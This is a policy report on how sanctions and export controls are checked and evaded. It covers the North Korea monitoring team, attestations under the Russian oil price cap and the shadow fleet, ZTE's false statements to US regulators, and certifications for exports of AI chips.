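North Korea's main objection is that the team has no authority. In January its UN mission said the team had been set up recklessly outside the UN system, and it dismissed the cyber allegations as invention, according to tportal's *UN oformio poseban međunarodni tim za praćenje sankcija Sjevernoj Koreji, Pyongyang bijesan*. Hou (2026) reports in *North Korea denounces MSMT as ‘ghost group’ over its overseas labor findings* that North Korea called the team a "ghost group" in September.

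The team lacks UN authority, but that doesn't affect whether its findings are true. North Korea hardly contested the main facts about overseas workers. The Korea Times' *N. Korea denounces sanctions report as 'illegal,' calls overseas labor 'legitimate'* (2026) quotes a foreign ministry spokesperson who defended the programme as "the exercise of legitimate rights" under agreements with other countries. The spokesperson was arguing about what the law allows, and came close to admitting that the workers are there.

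The charge of one-sidedness is harder to answer. The team's eleven members are the United States and its allies and partners, so no Russian or Chinese expert can challenge a draft. The Panel's account of the *Yuk Tung* embarrassed American banks and a British insurer. A team that answers to the American and British governments has less reason to publicise such failures, even if its findings about Russia are accurate.

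Some Security Council members also feel the team carries less weight than a body the Council appointed. Security Council Report suggests the team could admit more countries and explain more about how it works. Adding states on reasonable terms with both sides would probably help most, though they might be reluctant to join a group that regularly accuses Russia and China.

In late October 2026 the eleven states and the EU issued a statement reaffirming their support for monitoring the sanctions and welcoming new American, Australian and EU measures over cyber activity and overseas workers. North Korea called the statement a "strategic failure", according to The Korea Times' *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'* (2026).

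The eleven states would still prefer a UN panel, and in September they urged the Council to restore the Panel with its former strength and structure, in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Joint Statement of the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team*. Russia could veto that proposal. Even if it agreed, a panel with the old yearly mandate would need its consent again twelve months later.

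## The Russian oil price cap: relying on signed attestations

The Western price cap on Russian oil relies on signed statements, or attestations, from oil traders, whereas the UN's limit on fuel for North Korea relies on reports from governments. In the cap's first months, regulators collected almost none of these attestations. Researchers who compared oil prices with shipping records found strong signs that many attestations given in 2023 were false. The governments behind the cap then demanded more paperwork, but much of Russia's oil now travels on tankers whose owners and insurers need no attestation.

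### What the cap allows

From 5 December 2022, companies in the G7 countries, the rest of the EU and Australia could ship, insure, finance or broker Russian crude only if the buyer paid no more than a set price, at first $60 a barrel. Caps on refined fuels followed in February 2023. These countries had also agreed to stop importing Russian oil, so the cap mostly affects sales to other buyers, mainly China and India.

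The coalition wanted to reduce Russia's revenue without taking Russian oil off the world market. European governments had earlier agreed to ban all services for Russian oil shipments. According to Global Witness, a campaign group that would prefer such a ban, the US Treasury feared that it would cut supply and raise petrol prices. A complete ban would have been easier to enforce than the cap, because a shipowner usually knows whether a cargo is Russian. Under the cap, whether a voyage is legal depends on the oil's price, which the shipowner never sees.

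The cap covers only the oil itself. Sellers must invoice freight, insurance and customs costs separately and at commercially reasonable rates, but a dishonest seller can hide part of the oil price in these charges. If oil is worth $80 a barrel and shipping it costs $10, the seller can invoice $60 for the oil and $30 for shipping and still collect the full $90, as long as a cooperating company runs the ship. gCaptain (2023) reports that in March 2023 Urals, Russia's main export grade, cost about $18 a barrel more on arrival than at export. Researchers speculated that some of the difference was going back to Russia, although freight was expensive at the time.

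### From the trader's invoice to the insurer's file

The US Treasury's sanctions office, OFAC (2023), sorts companies by how much they know about the oil's price. Traders and commodity brokers know the price, so they must keep invoices, contracts or receipts. Banks, ships' agents and customs brokers must ask for those documents where practicable, and otherwise get a signed attestation from their customer. Shipowners, insurers and flag registries don't normally see prices, so they need only an attestation.

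In a typical case, a trader buys a cargo from a Russian company and hires a tanker. The trader attests to the shipowner that it paid no more than the cap, and the shipowner then signs an attestation for its insurer. On OFAC's sample form, the signer can confirm either that it has seen the price or that it has obtained someone else's signed attestation. A shipowner can therefore sign truthfully without knowing what the oil cost. The insurer relies on both attestations, but only the trader has seen an invoice. If the trader lied, an auditor could read every form in the insurer's files without detecting the lie.

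Under most US sanctions, OFAC can penalise a company that broke the rules without knowing it. But for the price cap, OFAC created a safe harbour that protects a company from penalties if it relied on a false attestation reasonably and in good faith and kept its records for five years, unless it "knew or had reason to know" that the attestation was false. Anyone who knowingly supplied the false attestation can still face civil or criminal action.

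Without this protection, many insurers would probably have refused all Russian cargoes, and the cap would have become the complete ban that Washington wanted to avoid. But the protection also gives insurers less reason to investigate a suspicious cargo, since they may then have to turn the business away. If they file the form without asking questions, they keep both the business and the protection, unless the warning signs were obvious.

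### Comparing attestations with prices

Researchers couldn't see the attestations, so they looked for cargoes that cost more than $60 a barrel but had used a coalition company's services. Unless an exemption applied, someone in the chain must have given a false attestation or failed to give one. Kozmino, a port on Russia's Pacific coast, was a good place to start because its ESPO crude sold for well over $60 in early 2023, when most Russian oil was cheaper.

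KSE Institute, part of the Kyiv School of Economics, combined official data on Russia's foreign trade with shipping information for the first quarter of 2023. It found that essentially all the Kozmino transactions were priced above the $60 cap and that more than half of the shipments used some G7 service. Some shipments must therefore have been priced above the cap and used G7 services. If, for example, 95% were above the cap and 55% used G7 services, then at least 50% did both.

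This is fairly strong evidence because it comes from prices recorded for actual transactions. Buyers in the data mostly paid for transport separately, so freight can't explain much of the excess. The inference still depends on the recorded prices being real and on the researchers having matched them to the right ships. Exporters had no obvious reason to overstate their prices to Russian officials, but KSE Institute campaigns for stricter enforcement, which is a reason to check its matching carefully.

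Average prices are weaker evidence because they don't show what any particular cargo sold for. Oil from Russia's Pacific ports averaged $73.14 a barrel that quarter, but half of it could have sold for $60 if the other half sold for about $86. The cap was supposed to produce two prices like this. A seller without enough ships of its own would accept $60 for oil that travelled on a Western tanker and charge the full price for the rest. To rule this out, researchers need the prices of individual cargoes, and at Kozmino those were nearly all above the cap.

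Global Witness studied the same port in December 2022 and January 2023 using market quotations. ESPO averaged $76 a barrel and never fell below $68. The group counted just under 60 shipments to China, carrying more than 40 million barrels, and checked who had owned, insured and sold them. At least 42% travelled on tankers with British or European insurance and 19% on Greek-owned ships. Global Witness concluded that the cap should have applied to as many as half of the cargoes, worth about $1.5 billion.

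The estimate is an upper figure, and it partly depends on where one trader was based. A commodity database listed a Geneva company as the seller of a quarter of the oil, but in Russian customs records, a Dubai company with almost the same name had replaced it as an exporter from June 2022. If the Dubai company was independent of Europe, it could lawfully sell above the cap. Global Witness did not accuse either company of a breach. The insurance figure doesn't depend on where the trader was based, but it assumes that no insured cargo sold for at least $8 less than the lowest quoted price.

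A later paper by KSE and two other institutes, described in GTR's *Prepare for price cap fraud as oil prices rise, maritime sector warned*, examined 77 million barrels shipped in early 2023 on vessels subject to the cap. At least 24 million sold above the cap of $60 a barrel, and the researchers had no price for another 23 million. The share sold above the cap was therefore between 31% and 61%. The paper attributed the violations mainly to buyers falsifying the records they gave to shipping and insurance companies.

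From mid-July 2023, Urals also rose above $60, so the problem was no longer confined to the Pacific. Lloyd's List's *Shipowners and insurers rely on unscrutinised attestations* tracked eight Russian export ports, where 300 tankers called in September. Of these, 137 had given Western insurers documents indicating compliance, while oil prices were assessed at $22 a barrel above the limits. The comparison assumes that those 137 cargoes sold for roughly the assessed price. An analyst also has to exclude Kazakh crude, which passes through Russian ports but isn't subject to the cap. On its own, the finding can't rule out that Western tankers were carrying genuinely discounted oil.

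GTR's *Russian oil sold above price cap had UK insurance, investigation alleges* reports that the Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), a Finnish research group, examined 47 cargoes of Urals crude that left the Black Sea port of Novorossiysk between October and December 2023. All 47 appeared to have sold for more than the cap of $60 a barrel, and 26 travelled on tankers owned or insured in coalition countries. Eight of them had British insurance and earned Russia £206 million, about £43 million more than they would have at the cap, which implies a price of around $76 a barrel.

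The studies leave little doubt that false attestations were common in 2023, but they don't prove that a particular trader lied. To prove that, an investigator would need the contract, the invoice and records of all payments for a single cargo, including any side payments. The statistics are most useful for choosing which cargoes to investigate.

### The insurers' reply and the new paperwork

The West of England P&I Club, a mutual insurer that had covered four of the eight British-insured cargoes, told GTR that insurers have "no access whatsoever" to purchase prices. It added that its cover ends automatically if an attestation proves inaccurate, so it would be wrong to say that it insures oil sold above the cap. This is a reasonable reply to the charge of knowing involvement, but automatic termination also means that a trader's lie can leave a tanker uninsured mid-voyage. If the tanker then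 spills its cargo, the victims may have to argue over who pays.

An insurer can still check published oil prices. When the market price is $22 above the cap, an insurer might well have "reason to know" that an attestation is doubtful, although a genuine discount is possible. The cap's critics and the insurers disagree mainly about how thoroughly someone who can't see the sale price must question a signed attestation.

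Regulators were not asking many questions either. Global Witness learned through freedom of information requests that by 15 February 2023 Britain's sanctions office had collected no attestations from traders and only five reports from shippers, insurers and similar companies, though some reports may have arrived later. OFAC told the group that it "doesn't 'collect' attestations", and Swiss officials said that they knew of no duty on companies to report them. A trader that expects its attestation to stay in a shipowner's files has little reason to fear signing a false one.

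The coalition tightened the rules in December 2023. Insurers could originally accept one attestation for a whole annual policy, according to LexBlog, so a shipowner could vouch for cargoes it had not yet loaded. Under the new rules, shipowners needed an attestation before every loading, and insurers needed one within 30 days of loading. Companies with access to itemised freight and insurance costs had to share them on request. If a customer refused to provide an attestation, the shipowner or insurer had to tell OFAC and stop doing business with that customer, or lose its protection.

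These changes ruled out blanket promises and made inflated freight bills easier to spot. They were less effective against a trader who writes $60 on a false invoice and charges a normal amount for freight. The reform's best measure against such a trader was the advice in the Price Cap Coalition's *Oil Price Cap (OPC) Compliance and Enforcement Alert* (2024) that companies should refuse the service and notify the authorities if market assessments indicate that Russian oil costs more than the cap. A market price is a useful check because the trader who signs the attestation doesn't control it.

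The alert also warned about newly formed companies with hidden owners and no history in the oil trade. A trader caught lying can register a new company in a few days, and a regulator can hold the earlier violations against that company only if it connects it to the trader. CREA found that Russian crude is often handled by opaque companies in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Hong Kong, which coalition courts cannot easily reach.

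KSE therefore proposed that only traders on an approved list should be able to give attestations. These would be established companies based in G7 or EU countries, where prosecutors could reach them, and governments would audit their transactions. This would probably work better than requiring more forms, because the person who knows the price would also have something to lose. However, many traders who now use Western tankers would lose access to them, and they could use other tankers instead.

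### Who has been punished

Each coalition member enforces the cap itself, and within the EU, individual member states are responsible for enforcement. A cargo sold by a Dubai trader, carried on a Greek ship and insured in London may therefore involve several authorities, none of which holds all the documents.

In October 2023 the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the owners of two tankers that had carried Russian crude priced above $75 a barrel while using American services. In April 2026 the EU banned transactions with the Russian ports of Murmansk and Tuapse and an Indonesian oil terminal, which it said were used to get round the cap (The Brussels Times, *EU tightens sanctions on Russia’s ‘shadow fleet,’ energy trade loopholes*). In July it added to its sanctions lists five oil traders it accused of circumventing the restrictions on Russian oil.

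Blacklisting is quicker than prosecution and works against companies that no coalition court can summon. But a government can blacklist a company without proving in court which attestation was false or who knew about it, so other insurers learn little about what they should have noticed.

### Leaving the system

A Russian seller can also avoid attestations by using a ship with no Western owner, insurer or other service provider. The "shadow fleet" consists mostly of older tankers with concealed owners. Some have doubtful insurance, and some hide their movements at sea much as North Korea's tankers do. But their operators don't have to lie about the price, because a company outside the coalition that uses no coalition services can carry oil at any price without breaking the cap. The Price Cap Coalition acknowledged that some of these ships may be complying with the relevant laws or may not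 be covered by them.

Stricter checks can push sellers into the shadow fleet instead of making them comply. In a simplified example, oil sells for $80 a barrel and the cap is $60, so complying costs the seller $20 a barrel. Using a shadow tanker costs an extra $10 a barrel. Lying on an attestation has an expected cost of $3, which is the penalty per barrel multiplied by the chance of getting caught, so the seller lies. If better checks raise that expected cost to $12, the seller switches to the shadow fleet. It will comply only if lying and using the shadow fleet each cost more than $20.

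The stricter checks in this example have some value, since the seller now loses $10 a barrel instead of $3. But the coalition no longer gets any documents about the cargo, and more old, poorly insured tankers pass the shores of coastal states. A lower cap has a similar drawback, because it takes more from sellers who comply and so makes both lying and leaving more attractive.

In September 2023, KSE judged that Russia had too few shadow tankers to carry all the oil priced above the cap, and predicted more false attestations for that reason. CREA estimated that tankers subject to the cap had carried about half of Russia's crude exports that August. According to *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (Wickenden, 2026), tankers owned or insured by G7 and allied companies were carrying 37% of Russia's seaborne oil by October 2026. Shadow tankers already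 under sanctions carried another 60%. The 2023 and 2026 estimates don't cover quite the same oil, and the coalition lowered the cap between them, so we can't tell how much of the decline came from stricter checks on attestations.

Governments have tried to discourage leaving by blacklisting ships. The EU's list reached 673 vessels in July 2026, but the 60% figure shows how many blacklisted tankers still find work. Shadow tankers also operate more openly than before. Wickenden counted 62 under the Russian flag in October 2026, and they delivered 47% of the fleet's Russian oil, up from 6% a year earlier. Over the same period, the number of shadow vessels sailing under false flags fell from 112 to 40. Operators who use the Russian flag have less need to deceive a foreign registry.

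### Whether the cap worked

Russian oil stayed on the market under the cap, as its designers wanted, at least at first. Economists disagree more about how the cap affected Russia's revenue. Ben Harris, then the US Treasury's assistant secretary for economic policy, argued in February 2023 that the cap gave buyers "extraordinary leverage" to negotiate lower prices. If so, it could reduce revenue even on cargoes that used no Western services, because buyers could cite the $60 cap when bargaining.

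KSE's economists found that the coalition was succeeding in keeping oil flowing while restricting Russia's income, but they attributed low prices mostly to the EU's import ban. Regional prices support that explanation. In the first quarter of 2023, crude from the Baltic ports, which had lost its main European customers, averaged $43.59 a barrel, while crude from the Pacific ports averaged $73.14 under the same cap. The comparison isn't conclusive, since the two regions export different grades and may depend on Western ships to different degrees. Still, the cap probably had little effect at the Pacific port of Kozmino, where almost nobody seems to have obeyed it.

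### The position in late 2026

The EU and Britain cut their cap to $47.60 in September 2025 and to $44.10 in February 2026. According to UNN's *EU lowers price cap on Russian oil* (2026), an EU formula sets the cap 15% below the average market price over 22 weeks, with a review every six months. The review due in July 2026 could have raised the cap sharply, after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz disrupted the oil market. According to gCaptain's *EU Targets Russian Shadow Fleet, Banks and Crypto*, the EU instead suspended the formula until 15 July 2027, which left the cap at about $44.

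Brent crude, the main international benchmark, was near $106 a barrel in mid-October (Fitzgerald, 2026, *US extends sanctions waiver on Russia's Lukoil until 2027*). A cargo of Russian crude on a Greek tanker could therefore comply only if it sold for about $62 a barrel less than Brent. Russian crude often sells at a discount, but such a large discount would be hard to reconcile with Russia's revenue from seaborne crude, which Wickenden found was the highest since at least January 2022. We therefore have more reason to doubt an attestation now than in September 2023, when the required discount was $22.

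In February the European Commission proposed replacing the cap on crude with the complete services ban that Europe had abandoned in 2022. The ban would remove the need for price attestations. In The Maritime Executive's *EU Moves Closer to a Full Ban on Russian Oil Shipping Services* (2026), sanctions lawyer Alexander Brandt warned that it might also enlarge the shadow fleet. In April the EU adopted only a legal basis for a future ban, to be introduced in coordination with the G7. In November the Commission proposed banning all tankers insured in Russia and blacklisting more than 70 further ships, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils new sweeping sanctions against Russia targeting banks, energy, sports*.

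The United States did not join the lower caps, but it did impose sanctions on Russia's two largest oil companies, Rosneft and Lukoil. From March 2026, as the war with Iran pushed up prices, it issued temporary waivers that let countries, initially only India, buy Russian oil. In September President Trump signed a law threatening tariffs of up to 100% on goods from the largest importers of Russian oil and gas, then waived its main penalties on 16 October, days before they were to take effect (Geo News' *Trump waives key Russia-related sanctions, tariffs before they take effect* (2026)). He had also agreed to lift sanctions on Russian exports in return for supplies of diesel.

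## ZTE: a company that made false reports while on probation

The governments behind the oil price cap often couldn't take action against a trader who gave a false attestation. The US government had much more leverage over ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecommunications equipment that depended on American parts. In March 2017 ZTE admitted to years of illegal exports and to lying about them. It accepted a suspended penalty under which it could lose access to American technology for seven years if it broke its undertakings. Four months later it sent the government another false report, which came to light when the government asked for records on 39 employees.

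### Exports to Iran and North Korea

American export controls can apply even when a Chinese company ships American goods from China to a third country. In 2010 ZTE signed contracts to build telecommunications networks in Iran that depended on American routers, servers and processors, and it never sought a licence. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security listed 380 violations in a charging letter attached to its *Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation and ZTE Kangxun Telecommunications Ltd*, and ZTE admitted all of them. TRT World's *US fines China's ZTE $1.2B for violating Iran, DPRK sanctions* reports that ZTE sent Iran $32 million of American equipment and made 283 shipments to North Korea.

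ZTE first planned to buy the American goods through Beijing 8 Star, a seemingly independent company that two ZTE employees had set up. Other companies wouldn't deal with a firm that had no credit or business history, so ZTE shipped most of the American goods itself. Its staff packed them between non-American goods to hide them in case customs officers opened a container. In 2011 ZTE's legal department warned in a report that the company risked large fines, prison for its managers and a ban on buying American products. Four senior executives, including the chief executive, signed the report, but the shipments continued.

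ZTE stopped shipping to Iran in May 2012, after a news report and a subpoena, but resumed by July 2014 through another Chinese company. Between August 2014 and January 2016 its outside lawyers told investigators that the shipments had ended in March 2012. The lawyers didn't know that this was false, but the senior managers who had approved the statements did.

ZTE also deceived the forensic accountants whom its lawyers had asked it to hire. In early 2016 a team of 13 employees deleted the later Iranian sales from ZTE's databases, and ZTE gave the accountants a falsified version. Any team member who talked would owe the company about $150,000. The lawyers then relied on the accountants' results when they briefed investigators. The accountants would have needed records from outside ZTE, such as those of its banks, customers or shippers, to find the deleted sales.

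In March 2016 the Commerce Department put ZTE on the Entity List, which names companies that generally can't receive controlled American goods without a licence. Four weeks later, on 6 April, ZTE began to correct its account. Like Iraq before August 1995, it mostly admitted things under pressure.

### What ZTE agreed to in 2017

ZTE pleaded guilty to conspiring to export illegally, obstructing justice and lying to federal agents. The penalties came to $1.19 billion, of which ZTE paid $892 million. For seven years, the bureau suspended both the other $300 million and an order denying ZTE's export privileges. If the bureau activated that order, nobody could supply ZTE with goods under US export controls or service the ones it already had.

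A federal court in Dallas placed ZTE on probation for three years under an independent monitor, who also served as the bureau's auditor. ZTE had to submit six audit reports to the bureau, along with certifications by its chief executive and chief legal officer, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the company was complying. For the last three audits, ZTE would propose auditors and the bureau would accept or reject them.

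An auditor who found evidence of an unreported violation would normally tell ZTE's chief lawyer first. If ZTE hadn't informed the bureau within 14 business days, the auditor had to. That was a long time to give a company that had recently deleted evidence, but the auditor could go straight to the bureau if that seemed wiser.

ZTE also had to answer the bureau's factual questions truthfully, except on matters covered by legal privilege or Chinese state secrecy. Under the general export rules, a statement made to the bureau remains in effect until its author corrects it, so a company that learns an old letter was false commits a further violation by staying silent.

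### The letters about 39 employees

The false report concerned staff discipline. On 30 November 2016, during the original investigation, ZTE wrote through its lawyers that it had disciplined employees involved in the violations and would soon take further action. The measures included letters of reprimand and cuts of 30% to 50% in 2016 bonuses. On 20 July 2017, while on probation, ZTE wrote again to say that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees, three of whom had belonged to the team that deleted the Iranian records. The two letters covered 39 people.

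On 2 February 2018 the Bureau of Industry and Security asked for a status report on everyone in the letters, including their current jobs and their pay and bonuses since March 2017. On 6 March ZTE's lawyers admitted by telephone that both letters contained false statements. ZTE had issued the reprimands described in the November letter only about a month after the bureau's request, and all but one of the relevant employees had received their 2016 bonuses. On 15 April the bureau imposed the seven-year ban and gave its reasons in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*.

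One request was enough because ZTE had made specific claims about named people. Reprimands should leave dated letters and bonus cuts payroll entries, so the bureau knew which records should exist. It also helped that nearly all the claims about bonuses were false. If, for example, 34 out of 35 employees had kept their bonuses, checking one at random would have exposed the falsehood 97% of the time. The hidden sales to Iran had been much harder to find.

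The check still depended on ZTE not forging the records, as it had two years earlier. Nobody has explained publicly why ZTE confessed this time. Forgery may have looked riskier by 2018, because a monitor was working inside the company and the employees and their banks would have had their own records of the bonuses.

The bureau could also have asked for evidence sooner. It waited until 14 months after the November letter. ZTE didn't plan to announce bonus figures until March 2017, but the bureau could have requested copies of the reprimands before it signed the settlement that month.

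Official accounts differ on who discovered ZTE's false reports. The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* attributes the discovery to the bureau's request for documents. But Judge Ed Kinkeade wrote in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Texas' *Order* (2022) that the monitor's team had caught ZTE. Both may be right, because the bureau received the monitor's first audit report in January 2018, weeks before it wrote to ZTE. If the audit prompted the request, the bureau needed someone inside the company to know what to ask.

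### ZTE's defence

ZTE argued that lying would have been irrational, because it would have meant risking a $300 million fine and a ban that "would effectively destroy the Company" just to avoid sending some letters and cutting some bonuses. It wanted the bureau to wait until the company had finished an internal investigation.

The Bureau of Industry and Security replied that ZTE's reasons made no difference to whether the statements were false. It added that ZTE had taken unwise risks throughout the investigation, including destroying evidence when it knew it was under suspicion. This is a good answer to the claim that ZTE would never have taken such a risk, but it doesn't explain why ZTE took this one.

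ZTE argued as if the company were a single person weighing costs and benefits. Suppose the promised bonus cuts were worth $1 million in total. Even ignoring the ban, a company facing a $300 million fine should lie to save that sum only if it thinks the chance of exposure is below 1 in 300. But the employees would keep the bonuses while the company paid the fine, so managers who wanted to protect colleagues or themselves might have calculated differently. Or one department may have promised the discipline and another never carried it out, though even then someone approved a letter confirming measures that nobody had checked.

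The bureau could have collected the $300 million and left the ban suspended. It decided against this because ZTE had made false statements even after paying $892 million, and another payment about a third as large seemed unlikely to stop them.

### The ban and the agreement that ended it

The ban cut ZTE off from American suppliers such as Qualcomm, which made critical parts for its phones and network equipment. According to the compliance lawyer Thomas Fox, this appeared to put the company's survival in doubt. On 7 June, less than eight weeks after the ban began, ZTE signed a new agreement with the bureau. It had to pay another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow before the bureau would lift the ban. The total penalties, including the escrow, were $2.29 billion, according to JD Supra.

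ZTE also had to replace the boards of both companies under the ban within 30 days and dismiss everyone at or above the rank of senior vice president. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement* changed the arrangements for checking ZTE and punishing it:

| | March 2017 | June 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Suspended ban | Seven years | Ten years |
| Suspended fine | $300 million, kept by ZTE | $400 million, in escrow at a US bank |
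| Who checks | Court-appointed monitor for three years, then auditors proposed by ZTE and approved by the bureau | The same monitor, plus a coordinator chosen by the bureau for ten years |
| Who first hears of a suspected violation | Usually ZTE's chief lawyer | The bureau and ZTE |
| Checks on American goods in China | Through an understanding with the Chinese government | Outside that understanding for transactions after 2 March 2017 |

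The escrow gave the bureau a penalty it could use more easily. Under the 2017 agreement, the bureau could demand the whole $300 million or impose the ban, and ZTE might have delayed payment. Under the new agreement, the bureau could immediately take all or part of the $400 million, so it could punish a lesser breach without threatening the company's existence.

The compliance coordinator has at least six staff and more access than most outside auditors, including a right to see relevant personnel, records and facilities. The coordinator sends reports to the bureau and to ZTE's chief executive and board, at least twice a year after the first year. ZTE pays for all this, which might tempt the coordinator to go easy on the company, but only the bureau can choose or remove the coordinator, and ZTE can't hire the coordinator until five years after the order ends.

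Many in Congress thought the administration was being too lenient with ZTE. On the day ZTE signed the agreement, senators from both parties announced an amendment to the annual defence bill that would have stopped the government from easing such penalties, even retroactively. But the bureau lifted the ban in July (Rubio, 2022). The coordinator was still working in 2022, so Congress had not undone the agreement.

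### The court's verdict in 2022

In October 2018 the Dallas court found that ZTE had violated its probation and extended it by two years, to March 2022. ZTE then cooperated better with the monitor, and for a time the company seemed to be making progress.

In March 2021 a grand jury in Georgia indicted Jianjun Yu, who had run a ZTE laboratory in New Jersey. Prosecutors alleged that he and a professor at Georgia Tech had obtained visas for Chinese researchers by claiming that the researchers would work at the university in Atlanta. According to Fox Business' *China's ZTE exits probation after US court ruling*, prosecutors did not charge ZTE itself. But a further crime would violate its probation, so Judge Kinkeade held a hearing.

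The evidence again came from records that could contradict a signed form. Door logs showed that the researchers were rarely or never in the Georgia Tech laboratory. Leases showed that some lived in flats near the New Jersey laboratory, more than 850 miles away, and that ZTE paid the rent. ZTE's parent company had reviewed and approved the spending.

The judge found the allegation true and held ZTE responsible. He needed only to find it more likely than not to be true, a lower standard than in a criminal trial. ZTE had known of the indictment for a year without telling the court. Payments for the scheme had continued into 2019, months after the senior executives left.

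He nevertheless did not revoke ZTE's probation. He gave some weight to ZTE's new management, its better controls and the monitor's work. He also doubted that he could still punish the company, because it had served the five-year maximum for probation and paid the maximum fine. A company in that position, he wrote, has "little to no incentive to comply or cooperate". He had seen some of this attitude from ZTE in its final year of probation. The monitorship ended with his ruling. It was the largest criminal monitorship in US history, according to Torres Trade Law's *ZTE's Court-Appointed Monitorship Comes to a Close*.

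The ruling also gives a rare public summary of the monitor's findings. ZTE started with almost no compliance programme. By 2022 it had programmes at the parent company and all the subsidiaries it controlled, although the judge questioned how well they worked. The monitor reported that ZTE had not set up programmes at every subsidiary and affiliate, had not corrected some improper exports of controlled goods, and relied on untested or flawed compliance software. Many of the dismissed executives were still involved in subsidiaries and affiliates. The 2018 agreement had forbidden ZTE to rehire them anywhere in the group without an exemption, but the ruling doesn't establish whether their involvement broke that rule.

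The Justice Department told the court that it wasn't in a position to prove the monitor's three complaints and suggested leaving them to the coordinator. The judge summed up ZTE's compliance record as "sometimes".

### New proceedings in 2025 and 2026

Reuters reported in December 2025 that ZTE might pay more than $1 billion to settle US allegations that it bribed foreign officials to win telecommunications contracts. The Standard's *China's ZTE may pay more than US$1 billion to the US* adds that one source thought the figure could reach $2 billion or more, and that the timing of any deal was unclear. ZTE confirmed that it was in talks with the Justice Department, according to Caixin's *ZTE Faces Renewed U.S. Scrutiny Over Alleged Venezuela Bribery* (2025). Because the allegations are years old, they are better evidence of ZTE's earlier conduct than of whether it has reformed.

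In August 2026 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates American telecommunications, accused ZTE of failing to submit the names of all its subsidiaries and affiliates. It made the same accusation against Hytera, another Chinese company. The FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture and Order* (2026) proposed a penalty of only $188,491, and a proposed penalty is not a final finding. But a regulator needs a full list to know which companies a violator's record applies to, and ZTE had once used Beijing 8 Star to hide its purchases.

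### Whether the threat worked

ZTE's conduct after the ban partly supports the view that the threat worked because the bureau had carried it out. The company removed its leaders, built controls almost from nothing and cooperated better with the monitor. However, it made these changes while new managers were taking over and more outsiders were checking its work, so fear of another ban may not have been the main cause. Cooperation also worsened in the last year of probation, as the court's power to punish ZTE was running out. The bureau's suspended ban still had years to run and evidently did not prevent the decline.

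The other view is that ZTE and other large companies learned from the reversal that Washington would not cut them off for long. The seven-year ban ended after three months, less than 4% of its term. A company that expects the same treatment will discount the threat, although probably not by 96%, since three months without essential parts can do lasting damage. To get the ban lifted, ZTE also had to pay $1 billion, lose its senior leadership and accept a coordinator it could not remove.

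The United States can restrict a big company for years, as it has done with Huawei, a Chinese equipment maker larger than ZTE. Huawei has been on the Entity List since May 2019, according to Silicon UK's *US Court Ends China's ZTE Probation*. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Tech Giant Huawei and Subsidiaries Convicted of Sanctions Violations* (2026) announced that a jury convicted it in November 2026 of violating sanctions on Iran and lying to banks. But the Entity List lets suppliers apply for licences, and Huawei stayed in business, so its case doesn't show that Washington would keep up a ban that was about to destroy a company.

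Carrying out the threat probably led to several years of better, though uneven, cooperation. Reversing the ban probably made the threat of a second complete ban less believable, so the money in escrow matters more.

To judge more firmly, we would need the reports of the monitor and the coordinator. The court sealed most of its case file, and the coordinator reports to the bureau and ZTE, not to the public. So outsiders can't tell whether the improper exports were clerical errors or sales to embargoed countries, or whether ZTE corrected them after 2022. They also can't tell how often the checkers compared ZTE's statements with records from outside the company, which the accountants lacked in 2016. The probation is due to end in June 2028. If the bureau releases the $400 million then, outsiders will know only that it either found no breaches or chose not to punish those it found.

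## AI chips: end-user statements and staged inspections

The US Bureau of Industry and Security, which punished ZTE, also controls exports of advanced AI chips. It could check ZTE's claims about 39 employees against payroll records, but those records can't show where thousands of servers are or who is using them. To find out, the bureau relies heavily on end-user statements, which buyers write and exporters pass on. In a case now before a federal court in New York, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company posed as the end user of about $2.5 billion of American servers. They say many of the servers went to China and the people behind the scheme showed inspectors replicas.

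### What the January 2026 rule asks

Developers train AI models on specialised chips, most of which the American company Nvidia designs. The United States has restricted sales of the most advanced chips to Chinese firms since 2022. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) relaxed this policy on 15 January 2026. Before then, the bureau presumed it would refuse a licence to sell Nvidia's H200 chip to China. It now reviews applications case by case if the exporter makes a set of certifications.

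A chip qualifies if its "total processing performance" is below 21,000 and data moves between the chip and its memory at less than 6,500 gigabytes a second. Total processing performance is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the number of bits in the numbers it works on. For example, a chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 16,000.

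The exporter's certifications cover very different kinds of fact, and some are much easier to check than others:

| What the exporter certifies | What an outsider could check | What an outsider would struggle to learn |
|---|---|---|
| The chips perform as described | A laboratory can test a sample | Very little |
| Exports to China stay within half of US shipments | Sales, shipping and customs records | Very little |
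| No American customer waits longer because of the export | Order books and customers' complaints | What the factories would otherwise have made |
| The buyer keeps the chips physically secure | The site, during a visit | What happens after the visitor leaves |
| The buyer screens its own customers | Whether it has written procedures | Whether its staff follow them |
| The buyer has named certain remote users | Whether those users exist and who owns them | Who else has access |
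| The chips are not for military use | Intelligence and some public records | What the chips compute, and for whom |
| The buyer will not pass trained models to undisclosed users | Almost nothing | Whether anyone has copied a model |

The rule is strictest about the first of these. A third-party laboratory must review every shipment in the United States before it leaves. The laboratory must be headquartered there and have no financial interest in any party to the sale beyond its fee. It can test a sample instead of every chip, but it picks the sample, so the exporter can't choose which chips are tested. The bureau can disqualify a laboratory at any time. The exporter still picks the laboratory and presumably pays it, which is a weakness, but a much smaller one than letting the exporter test its own goods.

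Laboratory testing is a good way to find out what a chip can do. But it ends before the chip leaves the country, and the rule doesn't require an independent body to check where the chip is six months later.

A company in China can rent time on a chip over the internet instead of buying one. The exporter must therefore also list intended remote users that are in, or have an ultimate parent company in, China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. It has to get the names from the buyer or someone else in the deal who knows them. An investigator can look up each name on the list, but would need the buyer's login and billing records to find missing users. A user that rents through a newly formed company in a country outside these eight may not appear on the list unless someone traces the company's owners.

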